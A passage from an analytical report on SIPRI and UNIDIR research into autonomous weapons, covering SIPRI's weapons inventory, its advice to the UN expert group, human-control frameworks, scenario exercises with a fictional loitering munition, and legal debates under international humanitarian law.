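That omission matters because much of the targeting technology developed in missiles and torpedoes. The sample also isn't comprehensive or random, so we can't infer from 49 out of 154 that about a third of the world's weapons with targeting software can fire alone. Each entry is a model, so one that never left the laboratory counts as much as one that dozens of navies have bought. Of the 17 active protection systems, only seven were in use.

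Open sources describe what a weapon can do much better than they describe how armies use it. The South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II was designed to warn and shoot intruders without human help. Prospective buyers feared mistakes, so the maker added modes that require a person's approval or supervision. The maker said that every current user had chosen the approval mode, but this was hard to check. The gun would probably still qualify as an autonomous weapon under the GGE chair's 2026 reading, which is based on what a weapon can do, regardless of its intended use.

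The most outdated finding is about machine learning. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that its use in weapons was still experimental and that deployment was unlikely in the near future. They knew of no deployed weapon that used it, but it was already used in intelligence work. The United States was said to have searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan with it.

In 2026, however, another SIPRI researcher, Blanchard, wrote in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons using AI were a "battlefield reality" in the war between Russia and Ukraine and were causing casualties daily. This is an opinion article that names no particular weapon, so it establishes less about numbers or types than an updated dataset would. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) includes "last mile targeting" among the roles of AI in weapons. In this role, software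 may take over the end of an attack when a weapon loses contact with its operator, so the same weapon could count as remotely controlled in one attack and autonomous in the next.

Later inventories have been narrower. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), from Royal Holloway and the University of Southern Denmark, covers the technology, history and use of 24 loitering munitions. Like SIPRI's inventory, it relied on open sources such as manufacturers' brochures and ministries' fact sheets, which made it hard to find out how armies really use the weapons.

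### Eight recommendations and the GGE's response

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their report with eight recommendations to the GGE. The best account of the group's work in 2025, which Boulanin co-wrote, is in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. The table compares the recommendations with that account and with the GGE's own results.

| SIPRI's advice, 2017 | What the GGE did |
|---|---|
| Discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS | Kept LAWS in its name and mandate |
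| Ask how autonomy changes human control, not when it is "full" | Made human control and judgment a central theme |
| Look beyond targeting, to swarms and intelligence processing | Kept to weapons that select and engage targets |
| Demystify machine learning | Stayed mostly neutral about technology |
| Work through case studies | Spent its 2025 sessions on readings of the rolling text |
| Learn from civilian industry | Did not make this a main theme in 2025 |
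| Protect civilian innovation | Adopted a guiding principle on this in 2019 |
| Keep civilian technology from being weaponised by non-state groups | Adopted a guiding principle on terrorist acquisition in 2019 |

SIPRI said that the term LAWS kept delegates arguing about how autonomous a whole weapon must be to qualify, and that discussing functions would give them a "more consensual" basis. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that states instead disagreed over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, while most states wanted to delete it because a weapon that only injures people or destroys property might escape the rules. As a compromise, the ICRC suggested clarifying that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded, which drew wide support.

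Delegates also discussed functions, but disagreed about them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues attributed the disagreement to states' interests in which weapons a future instrument would cover. If that is right, SIPRI's advice was never going to bring consensus, because a government that wants to protect a weapon can still do so when the talks are about functions.

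The closer matches don't prove influence either. Campaigners, the ICRC and UNIDIR had been urging delegates to focus on human control since at least 2014. Several delegations already feared that a new protocol would hold back civilian technology, and Boulanin wrote the second working paper, *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), in response. The research suggested that civilian and military projects usually diverge late, when developers adapt a technology to its users, so any monitoring should concentrate on that stage and leave basic research alone.

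### From weapons to decision support

SIPRI followed up the advice to look beyond targeting by weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compared autonomous weapons with software that gives people information for targeting decisions. Such software may flag an object in an image, predict enemy movements or recommend an attack. Interest in the software had grown after reports that Israel had used it in Gaza and that Russia and Ukraine were also using it. The study drew on earlier SIPRI research, a literature review and consultations with selected experts. The Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded it.

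Blanchard and Bruun divided targeting into four phases: setting goals, choosing targets and means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision support can affect several.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a school bus for a military truck may attack it at once, whereas if decision-support software makes the same mistake, someone still has to act on it. In principle that person can catch the error, but they may trust automated advice so much that they approve whatever the software recommends. The legal concern with an autonomous weapon is whether its user can foresee and control what it does, while with decision-support software it is whether people still make the legal assessments themselves.

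The boundary is not always clear, because much depends on how an army sets up the system. An officer with a few seconds to approve each target on a long list of recommendations may exercise less judgement than one who sends a Harpy against a known radar site.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no special arrangement for it. They thought the evidence could justify any of the three and treated the choice as political. That is candid but gives little help to a delegate who has to choose. They did advise states to consider whether a dedicated process was needed, to apply what they had learned about human control of weapons, and to commission research on the gaps.

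The GGE did not take up the subject. The UN General Assembly arranged separate informal exchanges on military AI for 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for those exchanges, warned that decision support can degrade the judgement it is meant to assist. This warning clearly overlaps with SIPRI's study, but people worried about excessive trust in automation long before 2025.

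### Who used the inventory

It is unknown whether states used the inventory. Bruun and colleagues cite several SIPRI studies in their account of the 2025 GGE sessions but name no delegation that drew on this one. National papers submitted since 2017 may still cite it. Four governments in the talks paid for the study, and SIPRI timed its launch for the delegates' arrival, but neither fact shows that delegations used it. It is also unknown whether states used the 2025 comparison with decision support. SIPRI itself used the inventory as a starting point for work on human control, as it had promised on its website, including a 2020 report with the ICRC.

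Campaigners' use of the study is documented. Stop Killer Robots lists *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* in its online library, which at least brought it to activists' attention. The campaign's *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper on ten newer weapons, describes older ones as mostly defensive, often fixed in place and close to their operators. This resembles SIPRI's finding, but the pattern was widely known and may not have come from SIPRI's study.

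The clearest case is *Killer robots* (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018), a briefing for UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN and belongs to the campaign. It cites the study by name and reports that SIPRI identified at least 381 "autonomous systems" for defence, including 175 in weapon systems. SIPRI had counted systems with at least one autonomous function, and more than half of them carried no weapon. It found 49 that could engage a target without direct human involvement, so a reader who remembered only the figure of 381 would have overestimated the number of such weapons almost eightfold, although the briefing does add that most of the armed systems were remote-controlled drones. The briefing went to supporters whom UNA-UK was asking to lobby their members of parliament for a ban.

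## Exercises and legal studies on human control

From 2019, SIPRI and UNIDIR studied how much soldiers must still decide when weapons can attack on their own. They brought experts together and asked them to apply the law to particular weapons.

### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) provides the framework that SIPRI's later work relies on. SIPRI and the ICRC produced the report, and the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded it. It draws on published research and a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts discussed fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

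The user of an autonomous weapon picks a type of target, an area and a period, and the weapon attacks when something in its surroundings matches. Unlike a soldier firing a rifle, who picks the target and the moment, the user switches on the weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike, when or where.

Autonomous weapons raise three legal difficulties. Weighing likely civilian deaths against military advantage requires a value judgement, but the weapon has only sensor readings. Circumstances also change, so a house that is a lawful target while soldiers are inside may not be one after they leave. Finally, users must limit a weapon's effects, which they can do only if they can predict those effects.

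Boulanin and his co-authors say an attack legally begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on it endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile. The user's judgement must therefore remain valid for the whole flight. Another view is that the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, which could be after the last human decision.

Some workshop participants thought better technology could overcome these difficulties, so that users of a more capable weapon would need less control over it. Others thought the law demands human judgement whatever the machine can do. Both groups accepted, as a minimum, three kinds of control:

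- **The weapon's parameters:** limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the effects, plus a way to deactivate the weapon if something goes wrong.
- **The environment:** using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- **Human supervision:** letting people watch the weapon and intervene. The authors call this control through human–machine interaction.

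### One loitering weapon under each control

For a later exercise, SIPRI invented the Alpha-100, a loitering munition that circles over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours and attacks armoured vehicles (Bruun 2024, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). It recognises them by shape, heat and height, with 85% accuracy in open surroundings and good weather, and 65% in cluttered surroundings. It cannot recognise people or civilian objects. To compare the kinds of control, suppose an army sends an Alpha-100 after enemy tanks, using one kind at a time.

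With controls on parameters, the army loads only tank signatures, cuts the flight to 20 minutes and has the weapon disarm itself afterwards. That restricts what the weapon looks for, but not what else is in the area. It will attack a tank parked beside a bus, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. It may also mistake a tractor for a tank and kill a farmer. We can't tell from the 85% figure how often that would happen, because it doesn't separate false targets from missed tanks, which only make the weapon less effective.

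With controls on the environment, the army uses the weapon only over a battlefield that civilians have left, so a false match is less likely to kill a family. But the enemy holds the ground, so the army cannot put up barriers or stop someone from driving in after launch. Wounded soldiers and medics, whom the law also protects, may still be there.

An operator who watches by video might spot the bus and call off the attack. But the enemy may jam the link, and the Alpha-100 is mainly intended for places where communication fails. Even with a good link, at its top speed of 300 km/h the weapon covers the last 500 metres in six seconds. Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from research on robots, by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

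People needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

If the warhead counts as a payload, one Alpha-100 needs three people and ten need 21, even though the weapon is meant to operate autonomously.

The joint report therefore recommends combining the controls and tightening some where others are weak. If jamming is likely, for instance, the army should choose narrower targets and emptier ground. This is sensible, but the report sets no thresholds and says detailed technical criteria might be counterproductive, so even a reckless commander could claim to have combined all three controls. The report also warns that a weapon that looks remotely controlled may in effect be autonomous if a person only rubber-stamps the computer's choice of target.

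### UNIDIR's table-top exercises

UNIDIR's *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) summarised six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. Governments nominated some of the experts and UNIDIR invited the rest. The published list has only 71 countries, including the United States, Russia and India, but not China or Israel.

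The experts considered four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target could move, whether people were inside it, whether the attackers knew its location, and how much danger civilians faced.

For each step of an attack, the experts chose among four arrangements. A person could do the task, approve what the machine proposed ("in the loop"), watch and intervene if necessary ("on the loop"), or leave it to the machine ("off the loop"). Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was desirable and lawyers what was permissible.

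| Step | Where the experts leaned |
|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | Most open to autonomy, though lawyers wanted a person to approve actions when civilians were at higher risk |
| Make the final checks | With civilians at higher risk, lawyers leaned towards direct control, while the others would accept human approval |
| Engage | Strictest control, except against a target in a known place with little or no risk to civilians, where opinions were spread almost evenly |
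| Assess the result | The widest spread of opinion, with military experts the most open to autonomy |

UNIDIR concluded that systems that perform every step without human control or supervision "are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". Autonomy in selected tasks might be feasible, desirable and permissible, depending on the circumstances.

"Unlikely to be" would fit the evidence better than "are not". UNIDIR reported that participants reached no consensus and that only a few chose full autonomy across the steps. The claim about feasibility is also hard to reconcile with the four loitering weapons in SIPRI's inventory that could already attack on their own. People plan those missions beforehand, but UNIDIR left such planning out of the exercises to save time.

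The technical judgements are now outdated, as are the remarks on narrow AI in UNIDIR's guide for delegates. The experts assumed gradual progress over five to ten years, and many expected AI to remain brittle and poor at new tasks for the foreseeable future. But more general AI may still be unreliable against an enemy who uses camouflage and jamming.

Exercises like these are useful for showing how experts reason and where they differ. The lawyers were generally more cautious than the soldiers, and the soldiers disagreed among themselves about weapons that work without a radio link. Some saw a major advantage in such weapons, while others thought a commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing. UNIDIR used the experts' scores to start discussion, not as statistics.

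Nobody tested a weapon or a crew. An expert who chooses "on the loop" assumes that the person watching will notice a mistake in time, but the Vincennes case shows that a crew can make mistakes even with accurate data.

### What the law asks of people

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) examines what IHL requires of the people who develop and use these weapons. It came from a year-long SIPRI project that included online discussions with legal experts. The paper concludes that respect for the law depends on being able to foresee the weapon's effects, operate it within the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to the people responsible.

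The legal studies found no general answer in international humanitarian law (IHL) to how much human involvement compliance requires. The answer depends on how one reads IHL. If the law is only about effects, an army may use any mixture of people and machines whose results are lawful. If it also obliges people to make the judgements, some decisions must stay with them even when a machine would do better. Better engineering will therefore not end the dispute. If tests proved that a weapon harmed fewer civilians than trained soldiers do, supporters of the first reading would be largely satisfied, but supporters of the second could accept the result and still object.

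*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) divided the problem into what IHL permits, prohibits and requires. It drew on proposals to the GGE and a workshop with 27 legal experts in November 2022.

States seemed to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform and carry out parts of their legal decisions, within limits, but where those limits lie remained in dispute. The experts gave four reasons for having limits: some rules are addressed to humans, accountability cannot pass to a machine, some judgements cannot be turned into technical indicators, and the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers the case.

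The prohibition concerns attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and lawyers disagree about what "specific" means. Some accept a class of targets, such as tanks, while others insist on one particular target. On the stricter reading, an attack by the Alpha-100 is legally doubtful even in a desert with no civilians, because nobody chose the particular tank it hits. The GGE's 2026 characterization would include the Alpha-100 but does not settle whether such an attack is lawful.

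IHL requires that users be able to reasonably foresee and limit what the weapon does. States disagreed about how much users need to know and how far in advance they may decide. Bruun and colleagues acknowledged that the workshop was in English, had few places and excluded some small governments that could not spare a legal adviser. Because so many answers depended on context, they recommended that states work through concrete scenarios.

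### The 2024 scenario exercise

SIPRI followed its own advice in January 2024. It invited 25 participants, mostly military lawyers and government advisers, with some experts from universities, civil society and the ICRC. They assessed the Alpha-100 and an anti-personnel weapon, the Beta-100, first as designs and then in particular missions.

Most participants accepted using the Alpha-100 against tanks where there were no civilians, even without communication, although a few objected to attacking any vehicle with people inside. When SIPRI changed the targets to pick-up trucks with mounted guns, more than half wanted a blanket ban. A tank is always a military object, but a truck is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, and that can change after launch.

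The participants split evenly over the Beta-100, which targets armed, uniformed soldiers in trenches and holds its fire if it detects raised arms. Opponents argued that software cannot reliably recognise surrender or injury because both depend too much on context. Supporters replied that the user, not the weapon, makes this assessment, and that the law allows some delay between the assessment and the strike if strict limits on time and area apply. All participants rejected a version that judged from posture and emotion whether a civilian was about to fight.

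An updated Alpha-100 used machine learning to raise its accuracy from 85% to 95%, but about half the group ruled the method out altogether. Their position makes more sense if users must understand the weapon well enough to foresee its behaviour than if the aim is only to make fewer mistakes. The other half thought tight limits on time and area could compensate for users' weaker understanding. Far more of the group opposed weapons that continue learning to recognise targets after launch.

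Bruun also found that most participants objected when at least two of these were unpredictable: the target, the environment and the system. That could be a useful rule of thumb for negotiators, though it comes from 25 people discussing two hypothetical weapons.

Bruun drew on these discussions to sketch a two-tiered approach based on "human agency", meaning that users can reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does. The first tier would ban designs and uses that make this impossible in all circumstances. The second would set conditions for all other autonomous weapons, such as realistic testing, trained users, detailed knowledge of the area and clear responsibilities.

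Participants found it much easier to agree on the second tier than on the first. Among technical features, they came closest to agreeing on a ban on learning after launch, and many thought that few features, if any, are unlawful in themselves. It is open to question whether such a first tier would prohibit anything that IHL does not already prohibit.

Most participants were IHL lawyers, and Bruun noted that they often cited ethics without explaining what they meant. She also reported the risk that discussing how to restrict a weapon makes it seem acceptable.

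### UNIDIR's regional study and scenario collection

*Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) is the report of a UNIDIR project to record how people in different regions and sectors think the law applies to autonomous weapons. UNIDIR began by drafting a background paper and described its main aim as taking stock of existing discussions.

In 2026 UNIDIR published a collection of 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, covering wars between states and wars involving armed groups. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) explains that each scenario comes with detailed legal questions but no answers. Governments can use the scenarios to compare how they read the law without revealing secrets. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina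 (2026) expected the scenarios to be especially useful to states with little capacity to model such situations themselves.

Leaving out the answers makes the collection easier for opposing governments to accept. It also lets two of them work through the same scenario and each finish more convinced of its own view.

### Whether existing law is enough

States that think existing law suffices point out that IHL already binds the users of every weapon and bans indiscriminate attacks. They add that a fixed rule could do harm. According to Bruun, the United States told the GGE in 2023 that banning these weapons wherever civilians are present might be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". In a town under attack, an accurate weapon with a small warhead might endanger fewer people than the alternatives.

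The ICRC (2025) argued that existing IHL strictly limits autonomous weapons and prohibits some of them, but that states should add rules to strengthen it and make it clearer for developers and users. The ICRC (2026) warned that the limits seen in practice were loosening. Armed forces have generally used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often under supervision, but recent trends point towards other targets and places. If this restraint has come partly from habit, armed forces could abandon it without any change in the law.

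Some people also object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes a joint appeal of October 2023 in which the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called machines targeting humans "a moral line that we must not cross". IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, so clarifying the law cannot fully answer people who object to a machine doing the killing.

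In SIPRI's exercises, lawyers given identical facts reached opposite conclusions, which weakens the claim that existing law is clear enough. The exercises don't prove that a treaty is necessary. States could agree on an interpretation without one, and a treaty that used the terms "specific objective" or "human control" without further detail would not resolve the lawyers' disagreements.

The camps are also closer together than their slogans suggest. In 2023 six states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles with prohibitions and other measures based on IHL. Fourteen others proposed a draft protocol. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the rules should be binding and go further than current IHL.

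Research limited to existing law is more useful to a government that prefers to work within it, so the choice of research questions wasn't neutral either. In March 2022 the United Kingdom proposed that the GGE write a document on how IHL applies to these weapons. It then paid for SIPRI's 2023 study and UNIDIR's regional report, both on that subject. The SIPRI study excluded ethics and other bodies of law. Other states had also asked for legal clarification, and there is no sign that the United Kingdom influenced the findings.

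### The three controls in the GGE's texts

Parts of the SIPRI–ICRC framework resemble what the GGE later wrote. On controls over the weapon's parameters, the group's 2023 report says, according to Bruun, that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage, and it also refers to limits on duration and geographical scope. The September 2026 report has elements on human judgment and on risk over a weapon's life cycle. These broadly match the joint report's emphasis on supervision and its advice to consider human control from the first study of a weapon onwards. Controls on the environment are more contentious, since states were still divided in 2023 over whether to rule out use near civilians.

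The overlap is unattributed, and the ideas could have come from many other sources. SIPRI (2020) announced the joint report as the first of its kind to outline specific control measures, but the report's footnotes list earlier papers on human control by the ICRC, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and the campaign group Article 36. The joint report took its phases of a weapon's life from the GGE's own 2018 report, so in that case the talks influenced the research. Armed forces were also already using exclusion zones and similar measures with sea mines and air defences.

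The framework most likely reached delegations through the ICRC, if it reached them at all. The ICRC's 2021 background paper on autonomous weapons cites the joint report, but the ICRC co-wrote that report, so the citation is not evidence that others adopted the framework. In its May 2021 position, the ICRC called for limits on targets, duration and area of use and raised concerns about use near civilians. Palestine took a similar position in 2023. But the ICRC had already submitted a paper on human control to the CCW in 2018, so the joint report may have recorded the ICRC's thinking more than shaped it.

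People also carried ideas in both directions. Netta Goussac, a co-author of the joint report, worked for the ICRC until 2020, then joined SIPRI, and had taken part in the GGE since 2017. At least two guests each attended three of the four rounds of expert discussion that SIPRI held between 2019 and 2024. Government lawyers could have taken SIPRI's categories home, or brought their governments' categories to Stockholm. A citation in a national working paper would be much better evidence of influence than similar wording, especially as the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, was still collecting reactions to the rolling text in its final year. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson 2026) describes an online meeting in January 2026 at which the chair presented his latest changes to observers, who include international organisations and campaigners with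 proposals of their own.
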